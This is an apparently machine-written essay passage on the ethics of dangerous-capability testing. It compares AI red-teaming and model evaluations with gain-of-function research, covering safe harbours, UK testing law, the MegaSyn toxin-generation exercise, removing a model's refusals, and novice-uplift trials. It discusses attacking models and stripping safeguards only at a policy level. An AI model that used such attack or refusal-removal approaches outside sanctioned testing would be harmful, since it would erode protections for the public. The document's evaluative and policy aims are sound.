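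Consent and private disclosure are in place here, but the public has much less evidence of repair than in the DNA study. AISI has no regulatory power, so it cannot require a developer to fix anything. Developers do not tell it how they train their best models, and it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, says developers strengthen their systems with its help. He is in a good position to know, but he is describing his own team's work, and his statement doesn't cover how many weaknesses remain open or how long the fixes last.

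AISI could publish the share of its findings that developers have fixed, and how long the fixes took, without describing any of its attacks. Outsiders could then judge whether those attacks were justified by the standard of the security tradition.

### Who may attack a system

A government institute or a developer's own staff can easily get permission to attack a model, but many independent researchers can't. These researchers may find weaknesses that an invited team would miss or that a company would prefer not to hear about. A company's terms of service may forbid them to provoke harmful answers, and those who do so anyway can lose their accounts or face legal action.

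In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from some liability if they tested in good faith and in the public interest, and followed established practice for disclosing security weaknesses. A technical safe harbour would protect them from having their accounts closed. In effect, the company would consent in advance to a class of tests, and the disclosure rules would replace a contract with each tester.

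The most important condition was that a company should not have sole discretion over what counts as good faith. According to the proposal, Meta and Anthropic had reserved that discretion for themselves. A company that judges its own critics can decide that an embarrassing finding came from a bad-faith tester. But a company cannot always tell a researcher from a criminal as requests arrive, because both ask for the same things. A workable safe harbour probably needs researchers to identify themselves beforehand to someone other than the company.

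The commitments are voluntary, so the proposal depends on the companies it would restrain. More than two years later, it is unclear how many have adopted both commitments in full. Even a full safe harbour would settle matters only between the researcher and the company. It could not permit anyone to break the criminal law, and it would not help outsiders harmed by a test.

### The British exception for abuse imagery

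The criminal law matters most for images of child sexual abuse. Creating or possessing such an image is a crime in the UK even if an AI model made it, so a developer risked breaking the law by testing whether its own model could produce one. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says this left developers unable to tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

The owner's consent isn't enough to justify testing whether a model can generate child sexual abuse images. Such images wrong the children whose likenesses or past abuse they exploit, and the company that owns the model has no right to consent on their behalf. Someone else has to decide that a test serves children's interests, and in Britain a government minister does this.

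In November 2025 the government announced an exception for authorised testers, which could include AI developers and child-protection bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation, according to The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing to prevent creation of* (2025). The exception also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The minister responsible for a set of regulations could authorise a tester, attach conditions, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A tester who broke the conditions could face a fine. Parliament has to approve the regulations, but not each authorisation. The government also promised to bring together a group of experts to design protections against leaks of illegal material.

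The bill became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 on April 29, 2026. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes the exception as a delegated power, meaning that ministers have to make regulations before anyone can rely on it. In July the law firm DWF noted that the Act was not fully in force and that some parts awaited further regulations. It is unclear whether ministers have since made the regulations that testers need.

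The delay matters because the same Act creates an offence of adapting, possessing or supplying a model optimised to produce abuse imagery, with a maximum sentence of five years. An evaluator would need the exception just to hold a copy of such a model. The exception defines testing as investigating whether a technology has been made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it. This clearly covers testing a model's safeguards, but it is less clear whether it covers malicious fine-tuning.

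The exception would permit tests without requiring them. The NSPCC, a children's charity, wants the law to compel developers to test. Without that requirement, or some duty to repair, a developer that suspects its safeguards are poor can avoid finding out by not testing them.

### The people who write and read the harmful material

The usual conditions on a security test do not address its effects on the people who carry it out. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares red-teamers' work with content moderation, in which employees review disturbing posts and decide what to remove. Moderators see material that other people have made, but red-teamers have to find ways to get the model to produce it, perhaps by playing an abuser in a long exchange. They then record the output, judge how harmful it is and start again. The paper argues that helping to create the material carries mental-health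 risks in addition to those of seeing it.

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) cites a study in which red-teamers, moderators and data labellers faced similar psychological difficulties. Prolonged exposure to traumatic material may cause lasting symptoms, change people's beliefs, and raise the risk of physical illness and substance abuse. The American psychiatric manual lists repeated exposure at work among its criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, and moderators have relied on this in lawsuits against their employers.

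Much of this evidence comes from moderators, police investigators and other people who deal with trauma. It suggests that harm to red-teamers is likely, but doesn't show how many of them suffer it or how badly. The risk must also vary with the subject. A biologist checking whether a model has corrected a laboratory procedure faces a very different risk from someone who tests for child abuse imagery all day.

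Most large platforms were slow to respond to the harm to moderators, but they now offer mental-health support and limit exposure to the worst material. An organisation that hires red-teamers should do at least as much from the start, because the harm is now well known. Before recruits accept the job, it should also tell them what they will see, since their consent means little otherwise. It should let them refuse a subject without losing work.

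Automation helps with part of the problem, because a program like the one AISI used can write thousands of prompts so that no person has to. But someone may still have to read the answers to judge whether they are harmful. The British government expects the conditions on its testers to be mostly technical, and care for those testers would be an obvious addition.

### Whether anyone can repair an AI model

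This defence depends on repair, and critics doubt that AI models can be repaired in the way software can. A programmer can often fix a software bug for good by correcting particular lines of code, but a language model has no such lines to correct. Its developer can train it to refuse a request that once worked, but people can reword that request in countless ways, and no test can cover them all. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, which is roughly what one would expect if most repairs blocked only the attacks they were designed for. On this view, red-teamers accumulate working attacks but produce little lasting safety.

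The objection is partly right, but it is based on a higher standard for repair than security professionals use. Software also needs constant patching, and Horvitz has compared what he wants for DNA screening to routine Windows updates. A fix that lengthens an attack from six hours to six weeks would deter most attackers, even though the model could still be broken.

The repair can also be made outside the model. The protein-design tools in Microsoft's study were open source, and the researchers did not change them. They repaired the software that screens DNA orders, which stood between a design and the physical toxin. The developer of a hosted chatbot can similarly add a filter, watch for suspicious accounts and close them. Once a developer has published a model's weights, repairs outside the model are almost the only ones that can still reach every user. These repairs work only if the harm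 has to pass through a checkpoint that somebody controls. Ordering DNA is such a checkpoint, but many other kinds of misuse, such as harassment or fraud, have no comparable one.

The repair has helped for now, but nobody knows how long it will remain effective. Wittmann and colleagues expect screening by sequence to become less effective as design tools improve, and software that would instead predict what a protein does is not ready for use. Still, the current position is better than the first results suggested. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues made harmless proteins with the same methods. Their results suggest that today's tools may be unable to produce a protein that both works and differs enough from the original to escape the patched software.

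A rough calculation shows how effective a repair must be for the test to make people safer. Let *a* be the chance that an adversary would find and use a weakness without the test, *b* the extra chance that the test leads an adversary to use it, and *r* the share of such attacks that the repair stops. The test changes the chance of a successful attack from *a* to (*a* + *b*)(1 − *r*), so it makes people safer if *r* is greater than *b* / (*a* + *b*). This assumes that all successful attacks are equally harmful and that the repair works equally well against all attackers, but neither assumption is quite true.

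Suppose adversaries have a 20 per cent chance of finding the weakness without the test, and the test adds 2 percentage points. A repair that stopped a tenth of the attacks would be enough to justify the test. An imperfect patch can therefore be well worth having, particularly if the testers keep *b* small by keeping their methods private. If nobody repairs anything, *r* is zero and the test only adds to the danger, unless it leads to some other protective decision.

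The repair has to be more effective when adversaries would hardly ever find the weakness by themselves. If their chance of finding it was 1 per cent and the test adds the same 2 points, the repair has to stop more than two-thirds of the attacks for the test to reduce the overall risk. The more original the attack, the harder it is to defend as a step towards a repair, and an evaluator who invents a danger that nobody else was close to discovering would need a nearly perfect repair.

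## The case against creating a danger in order to study it

Some dangers, such as a virus that spreads easily between people, cannot be patched once they have left the laboratory. A vaccine against such a virus may arrive too late for most of the people who need it. Some people conclude that nobody should create a grave danger in order to study it, however good their reasons.

Critics object in part to the knowledge such work produces. An evaluator who builds a weapon to understand the threat learns how to make it and that it works, which is also what an enemy would most like to know. The evaluator may need this knowledge for only a few months, to design a vaccine or choose a safeguard, but it stays in files and people's memories long after that work ends.

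Other governments also can't verify why a country is creating a dangerous capability. They see a rival building a weapon and saying its reasons are defensive, but a rival preparing an attack would say the same. If they respond with programmes of their own, the first country ends up in more danger.

Finally, an accident or a theft could cause the disaster that the evaluator wanted to prevent. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax to American journalists and senators, infecting 22 people and killing five. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army biodefence laboratory, which would mean that the attack came from a programme for defending against such attacks. A later review by the National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

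One argument for building the worst case first is that an adversary will create the danger anyway. This is sometimes true. For example, someone will remove the refusals from a popular open-weight model whether or not an evaluator does. But the worst dangers tend to take the most skill, money and time to create, so adversaries are less likely to manage it without help, and if none would have, the evaluator has created the entire risk.

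Some AI tools help to engineer organisms, and only laboratory work can show how often their predictions are correct. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) nevertheless says that nobody should make a biological agent solely to check a tool's prediction that it would be highly pathogenic. Pathogens, unlike chemicals, spread from person to person, so a small laboratory mistake could have very large consequences. The paper accepts that governments may therefore never be able to quantify how much AI adds to the risk of a biological attack.

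That is a drawback, because a government that cannot estimate a risk will find it hard to decide how much to spend on reducing it. The words "sole purpose" also leave a large gap, because researchers can usually name a second purpose, such as testing a vaccine. The hardest disputes in biodefence have been about work with that kind of second purpose.

### What the Biological Weapons Convention permits

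The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, and 185 states had joined it by the time of the 2024 paper. In the first part of Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work is medical, such as making vaccines, while protective work includes developing masks and detectors. The second part bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict, and it makes no exception for protective purposes.

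Under the first part, an agent's legality depends mainly on what its holder wants it for. This is sensible, because a ban on anthrax itself would also have banned research on anthrax vaccines. But it means that two labs can hold the same agent, one legally and the other illegally, and an outsider can't always tell which is which. The treaty has no inspectors, and nobody checks the annual declarations that its members exchange about their biodefence work.

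The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a huge weapons programme in secret. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in that programme who later moved to the United States, said he had believed that the Americans were doing the same.

### Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson

In biodefence, threat assessment means making or testing elements of a weapon to learn what an enemy could do. On September 4, 2001, the New York Times revealed three secret American projects of this kind.

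In Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb for spreading germs, because it feared that such devices were for sale and wanted to know how well they worked. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency tested whether a terrorist group could build a small germ factory from equipment on the open market without attracting attention. The agency built one in the Nevada desert, used it to grow harmless bacteria, and went unnoticed. In Jefferson, which was still a plan, the Defense Intelligence Agency wanted to reproduce a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reported making, to see whether the vaccine that American soldiers received would still protect them.

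The Bush administration said all three projects were defensive and complied with the treaty. Bacchus was fairly easy to defend because its product was harmless. Jefferson had an obvious prophylactic purpose, and testing a vaccine requires only a small quantity of the agent. The problem with Jefferson was more practical than legal, because another country would have stored a strain that might defeat the vaccine.

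Clear Vision was the hardest to defend, and officials under President Clinton had already argued about it. A bomblet is a means of delivery, and Article I's ban on means of delivery has no exception for protective work. The project could be defended on the grounds that the treaty bans only devices "designed" for hostile use, which an experimental copy is not, but a government could say the same about any prototype until it ordered large-scale production.

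The United States made suspicion more likely by leaving the projects out of its annual declarations and by rejecting, in July 2001, a draft agreement that would have added inspections to the treaty. American officials would hardly have accepted Iran's word that an Iranian bomblet was for research. Political scientists call the resulting problem a security dilemma. One state takes a step to protect itself, others cannot tell that the step is defensive and respond in kind, and everyone becomes less safe.

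It is hard to show that any government started or expanded a weapons programme because of these projects. Alibek's account suggests that secrecy can produce the same suspicion even when there is no weapons work to hide. This weakens the claim that threat assessment provokes rivals, but it strengthens the case for declaring such work, because a government that hides its defensive projects gives rivals no evidence against their worst suspicions.

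Bacchus also differs from the other two projects in a way that matters for AI. Its researchers didn't have to make anything dangerous to find out whether anyone would notice. Jefferson required something dangerous, because the vaccine could only be tested against the modified strain by using that strain or something very like it.

### The ethics of making a pathogen worse

Biologists had a similar dispute a decade later, this time mostly in public. In 2012 two teams reported creating strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal stand-in for people in flu research. They wanted to know whether the virus could evolve in nature to spread between humans. Ron Fouchier, who led one team, called his strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

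Supporters said the results would help spot dangerous strains early and prepare vaccines. Critics doubted this, and feared that the papers would help someone make a weapon or that the virus would escape. In 2014, after accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 at government laboratories, the US government paused funding for such work on influenza and two coronaviruses. It also commissioned an ethical analysis.

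*Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016) sets out eight principles. A study can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree, rather than passing or failing, and how well it meets them places it on a scale from praiseworthy to unacceptable.

| Principle | What makes a risky study more acceptable |
|---|---|
| Research imperative | The question it asks is important |
| Proportionality | It is likely to answer that question, and to bring benefits that outweigh its risks |
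| Minimization of risks | No safer research would do as much good, and the researchers have taken reasonable precautions |
| Manageability of risks | People could control the consequences if something went wrong, though a very important study may justify risks that they could not |
| Justice | The risks do not fall mainly on certain people or on those unlikely to benefit, and anyone harmed receives compensation |
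| Democracy | The decision reflects the public's values and its willingness to take risks |
| Evidence | Good evidence supports the decision, including evidence about who gains, who loses and what the public wants |
| International outlook | Other countries accept the research and have had a say in it |

The list is useful because it covers more than risks and benefits. A study might be worth its risks overall and still be unjust to people who live near the laboratory. But Selgelid lets a strong result on one principle make up for a weak one on another, and says outright that a more important study can justify less manageable risks. Someone who wants to do a dangerous experiment nearly always thinks it is very important, so a scale without a cut-off may not restrain them.

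Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani had made a stricter demand in 2014. They argued that researchers should not create new potential pandemic viruses when safer methods could answer the same questions or serve public health as well. They thought such methods existed, such as comparing strains found in nature or studying parts of a virus that cannot infect anyone. Evans, Lipsitch and Levinson (2015), in *The ethics of biosafety considerations in gain-of-function research*, traced the demand to the Nuremberg Code, the rules on human experiments that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. The code requires that an experiment's results be "unprocurable by other methods" and that its risks be in proportion to its humanitarian benefit. Evans and colleagues argued that these rules should also protect the public from experiments that involve no human subjects, because an escaped virus endangers people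 who never agreed to take part.

Lipsitch and Galvani also estimated the risk of an accident. Fouchier's team had worked at the second-highest level of containment, with extra precautions. American laboratories at that level had recorded infections at a rate of at least 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. If ten laboratories work for ten years at that rate, the chance of at least one infection is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. Most infections would not start a pandemic, and the extra precautions should lower the rate. But a risk that seems negligible for one laboratory can be substantial for a whole field.

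Whether a safer method could have replaced Fouchier's experiment depends on how narrowly the researcher states the question. His defenders could reply that comparing natural strains can't show what a virus might evolve to do next, and perhaps only the dangerous experiment can show whether this particular virus can acquire this particular ability. But there are many safer ways to make progress on the broader question of how to prepare for a flu pandemic.

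### Current American policy

The policy that the United States Government (2026) issued on July 20 relies less on weighing and more on prohibition. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means work with a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and that could seriously harm society. Those outcomes are:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful;
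2. weakening immunity or vaccines against it;
3. making it resist treatment or escape detection;
4. making it hardier or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
6. making a population more susceptible to it;
7. re-creating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson interprets the ban as covering both the ferret experiments and any revival of the 1918 flu virus. He supports the policy and writes for Biosafety Now, which campaigns against such research.

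An independent panel must review any project that might produce one of these outcomes before a federal agency can fund it. The researchers must submit a plan for changing the experiment so that the dangerous result does not occur. They cannot win approval for the dangerous version by promising better containment, which is the main way the policy is stricter than Selgelid's scale. If the work later seems to meet the definition of dangerous research, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that seriously breaches the policy can lose federal funding for the life sciences for up to five years.

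But the ban is not absolute. Under a footnote, reviewers should weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the potential harm, which restores some of the balancing that the ban seemed to exclude. Agencies can request a 30-day review for work that is critical to national security, though this does not exempt the work. The policy also covers only federally funded research, and the United States Government acknowledges that stopping the rest would need new legislation.

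The policy is not yet fully in operation. In May 2025, President Trump ordered that the previous rules be replaced within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement took more than 14 months. Projects that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has identified as potentially dangerous remain paused until NIH issues guidance, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The review panel is due by October 18 and the guidance by mid-November.

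Microbiologists have objected that the definition is too broad. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warns that shutting down this research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safe facilities and training. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson challenges similar critics to name one case in which dangerous gain-of-function research helped to develop a diagnostic test, a drug or a vaccine. The challenge is fair, but few people have done this work for long, so it would have few successes to show even if it were useful.

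The definition also depends heavily on judgement. Research counts as potentially dangerous if experts would expect a listed outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", but experts disagree about what an experiment is likely to produce, so two panels could reach opposite decisions about the same study. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) therefore recommends that agencies adopt a transparent framework with objective criteria.

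The policy leaves most computer work unrestricted. Researchers may develop software and use it to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The restrictions apply once somebody proposes to physically make an agent designed this way. For AI in biology, the White House will instead convene a group of agencies to monitor it, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

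### The MegaSyn exercise

A drug-discovery company had already tested how dangerous a design alone could be. According to Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022), Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had to prepare a talk on how people might misuse drug-discovery AI for a conference hosted by Spiez Laboratory. The laboratory is a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and their colleagues changed MegaSyn, the company's program for generating new molecules, to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them.

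In less than six hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules that scored within the range the team had chosen. Some were known chemical weapons that had not been in the training data. Others were new, and the software predicted they would be more toxic than known weapons. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* presents the exercise as a thought experiment that became a "computational proof". The team made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as toxic as predicted or how many a chemist could produce.

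Later accounts have often presented MegaSyn's computer predictions as established fact. Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, write that MegaSyn discovered over 40,000 molecules more toxic than the best-known toxic agents. The summary by Patja, Sewell and colleagues (2022), in *Sean Ekins and Filippa Lentzos on a Teachable Moment for Dual-Use*, says that the program could design thousands of new biochemical weapons within hours. Such exaggeration can mislead policymakers about where the difficulty lies, and it makes the work look easier to malicious readers than anyone has shown it to be.

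The exercise is a borderline case for refusing to create a danger in order to study it. The team created no substance that could leak, used a program it already had, and warned people who could act on the warning. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the resulting paper as a "wake-up call" for drug companies. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the team briefed the White House science office.

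The experiment created a list of promising poisons that had not existed before, and publishing it showed others how quickly such a list could be produced. The team wrote that it had crossed a grey moral boundary, because it could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to generate them again. The company also learned less than the headlines implied. It found that its software would produce candidates, but it could test whether they worked only by making them, which it rightly refused to do.

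von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, thinks the alarm unreasonable and remarks that the world already has enough chemical weapons. This is an argument about marginal risk, and it is strong for chemical weapons. An attacker who can't make a known poison gains little from a list of unknown ones. The argument is weaker for pathogens, because a new virus could spread in a population that has no immunity to it, which makes novelty much more valuable to an attacker.

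The MegaSyn experiment seems defensible, mainly because the team designed the molecules without making them. But it could have made its point with far fewer than 40,000 molecules, and a smaller run would have left less dangerous information to protect. American policy would not have stopped the experiment even if the molecules had been pathogens, because the work was done entirely on a computer.

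### How far the comparison with AI holds

*Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, an internet forum post, asks whether AI research has its own form of gain-of-function work, and how researchers could test a tool for detecting dangerous abilities without first building some of those abilities. One reply points out that in biology the term covers only a few functions, such as the ability to spread or to infect new hosts, so AI researchers would have to decide which functions count. Another says that all technology gives matter new functions and that only the danger of the function is important. Both replies are correct, and they suggest comparing particular evaluations with particular experiments instead of asking whether AI evaluation as a whole resembles virology.

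Accidental release is less of a worry with an AI model than with a virus, at least while the model is in storage. A virus can infect a careless worker and spread, whereas an evaluator can keep a model's parameters on an isolated computer and delete them after the test. Running the model with tools and internet access is riskier, as AISI's July test showed.

Theft is a greater worry. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the evaluator may delete it later without knowing that another copy exists. The thief can make more copies for almost nothing and send them around the world within hours. Someone who steals a virus still needs a laboratory to grow it, while someone who steals a large model may need expensive computers to run it but can rent them, and doesn't have to repeat the evaluator's work. Being able to delete the model easily therefore helps the evaluator only if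 security was good enough beforehand.

Someone who steals a model also faces other obstacles before they can hurt anyone with it. A terrorist with a perfect biology assistant still has to obtain DNA and do the laboratory work, and a company that screens DNA orders might stop them. This makes a harmful biology model considerably less dangerous than the pathogen it might help to create. Someone using a model trained for hacking faces fewer obstacles, because the targets are already connected to the internet. The comparison with gain-of-function research is therefore closest in cybersecurity.

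The evaluator may also be exposing an ability that the model already has, whereas Fouchier's team gave its virus a new one. Wain-Hobson distinguishes research on viruses that are dangerous in nature from research that makes a virus more dangerous, and thinks it would be a dereliction of duty not to do the first kind. Removing a model's refusals resembles that first kind. When OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals, it mostly exposed knowledge that anyone could have exposed once the model was released.

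This defence doesn't cover training that adds capability, even if the training turns out to achieve little, because the evaluator can't know that in advance. It is also weaker for a model that only its developer holds. Even if the ability is latent in the parameters, outsiders can't reach it until the evaluator makes an unguarded version that someone could steal. Many abilities are also hard to classify as old or new. Shevlane and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to separate eliciting a danger from advancing research on it.

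A developer that finds its model too dangerous can also decline to release it, which largely removes the threat from that model. Nobody can stop H5N1 from evolving, so the ferret experiments could at best help people prepare. An evaluation is therefore more useful than a gain-of-function experiment, provided the developer would act on a bad result. It also tests the same model that people would use, whereas a laboratory virus may evolve differently from a wild one.

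But the same choice makes Lipsitch and Galvani's demand harder for a developer to meet. An offensive evaluation may be the only way to find out how dangerous the model would be after release, though withholding the weights is a safer way to protect the public and requires no dangerous model at all. A company may still have good reasons to release a model, such as helping researchers who need one they can modify. It then has to count the risk of the evaluation among the risks of the release, and it can't claim that it was forced to take that risk. It would also have to consider harmless proxy tasks as an alternative before running the evaluation.

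One argument against creating dangerous models in order to study them is that AI evaluators have no settled safety regime. American biologists have worked under federal guidelines for nearly 50 years, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), with committees at each institution and containment rules that depend on the organism's risk. The agency now proposes to extend the rules to all biohazards and to reduce the burden on low-risk research. AI evaluators have no agreed levels of containment and no standard definition of an accident. OpenAI chose its own outside reviewers for gpt-oss, whereas members of the new American biology panel must have no conflicts of interest.

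No one can yet repeat Lipsitch and Galvani's calculation for AI. They had many years of records of laboratory infections, but there is no comparable public record of stolen models or failed containment during evaluations. An evaluator who says the chance of an escape is tiny may be right, but at present has little evidence for it. Even a tiny chance per test could add up if the field tests hundreds of models a year.

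The gpt-oss study does well by Selgelid's principles on the importance of its question and reasonably well on precautions, since OpenAI did not release the altered weights. It does worse on justice and democracy, because the company stood to gain from a reassuring result, while the public shared the risk of the weights being stolen and had no part in the decision. Skipping the study would not have been fairer to the public, which also bears the risk of untested models. Having a public body approve such studies in advance would better address the objection.

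The security dilemma could be worse for AI than for biodefence. A germ factory needs a building, equipment and supplies, which inspectors could at least look for, although Bacchus showed that a small one can easily escape notice. Training a model for attack uses the same computers as any other training, and an outsider cannot see what the trainers reward. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention mentions agents and weapons but not software that could help design them.

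A private company that tests its model before publishing it probably alarms foreign governments less than an intelligence agency would, and the company can publish its method and results, as OpenAI largely did. The dilemma is more serious when a government evaluates in secret, particularly in cybersecurity, where the model it trains to estimate the threat could immediately be used as a weapon. Such a government could disclose that the evaluation took place, who oversaw it and what became of the model without revealing its methods, but the United States did not disclose even this much about Clear Vision.

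## The case for measuring danger with harmless proxy tasks

The Pentagon's Bacchus team grew harmless bacteria. It would have learned little more by growing deadly ones, because the purchases and the building would have looked much the same from outside. People who favour proxy tasks think evaluators can answer many questions about dangerous AI models in the same way. The evaluator works out what makes a harmful task difficult, finds a harmless task that is difficult for the same reason, and tests whether the model helps with it.

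Supporters of this middle position want developers to learn what a model can do before releasing it, without creating a grave danger in the process. This is possible only if evaluators can separate a task's difficulty from its danger. They often can in laboratory biology, because keeping cells alive and uncontaminated takes much the same skill whatever the cells are for.

### The main kinds of proxy

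Question sets are the cheapest proxy tasks to run. The better ones are designed to test the tacit knowledge that written instructions tend to leave out. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions on diagnosing and fixing problems in experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 per cent on the portions they took, while the latest models score between 55 and 61 per cent. OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss were also mostly question sets. A high score shows that a model knows the remedy for a failed experiment, but not that a beginner would notice the failure, describe it properly and carry out the remedy.

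Laboratory proxies test those further steps by having people do the physical work with organisms that don't cause disease. These tests are expensive. Jasper Götting of SecureBio says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that a jump in cyber capabilities is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology would typically take "costly and slow wet-lab experiments". Funding may now be less of an obstacle, since the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

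The usual proxy in cybersecurity is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to break into. It is also the proxy closest to the real task, because breaking into a simulated network takes much the same steps as breaking into a real one. The main difference is that a simulated attack has no victim. However, an undefended range makes an attack look easier than it would be in reality. The model also uses the same skill it would need for a crime, so the test is harmless only while the model stays inside the simulation.

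Human uplift studies can use any of these tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices eight sets of questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models from mid-2025 scored 27.7 per cent, and novices with only the internet scored 5.1 per cent. Over all the tasks, access to models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

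The advantage of having a model disappeared on one long virology problem. Everyone had received the key scientific paper, and novices without models did slightly better than those with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that, with the paper in hand, participants only had to read the right source rather than search for it. If so, much of the uplift on a task like this may come from help with finding information.

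### The randomised laboratory trial

Participants in that study did no laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help beginners with the physical work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers were off.

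Together, the five tasks were a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The next three were the core tasks of growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. The fifth was a measurement exercise. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

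Only 4 of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), against 5 of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference too small to be meaningful. The group with models did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the group without, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. People with models got further through the procedures too, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

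The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, but so few people finished that the main comparison had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that models multiply the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate hindrance and more than a doubling, though the estimated probability of at least some benefit was 85.5 per cent.

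The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but weak evidence that the models gave no help. It also can't show whether a beginner could have done the whole job, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and kept the tasks separate.

### Whether the result applies to later models

How long the finding will hold depends on why the novices failed. If they lacked manual skill and a trained eye, a better chatbot might not help them much. The trial gives some support to this explanation, since both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. But if the novices failed because the models gave bad advice, the next generation of models could fix that.

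Bad advice from the models seems to explain much of the trial's result. In the DNA task, the models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with access to models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes an analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND. The analysis found that the models were frequently wrong, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, and that the accuracy of models' advice had risen by 2026. The trial's result is therefore considerably less reassuring about current models than about the ones it tested.

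It is also uncertain how much protection the remaining barrier provides. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. If that is right, a trial of a difficult procedure could find little uplift while an easier route remained available. Guesses about which skills are hard can also be wrong. The trial's researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet.

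### Why passing a proxy proves little

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, had earlier pointed out that a model that fails an easy version of a dangerous task probably can't help with the real one, but the real task may still be far beyond a model that passes. A model that knows obscure facts about viruses may be unable to fix a failing experiment, and one that can fix an expert's experiment may still be useless to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask.

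Passing a hard proxy task is stronger evidence of danger than passing an easy one. Suppose that any model able to help with the real task would also pass the proxy. Let *d* be the chance, before the test, that the model could help with the real task, and *t* the chance that it will pass the proxy. If it passes, the chance that it is dangerous rises from *d* to *d*/*t*. If *d* is 10 per cent, passing an easy test that the model had an 80 per cent chance of passing raises the chance of danger only to 12.5 per cent, while passing a hard test that it had a 20 per cent chance of passing raises it to 50 per cent. A failure lowers the chance to zero, but only if the evaluator has drawn out everything the model can do, which was hard to be sure of even with gpt-oss.

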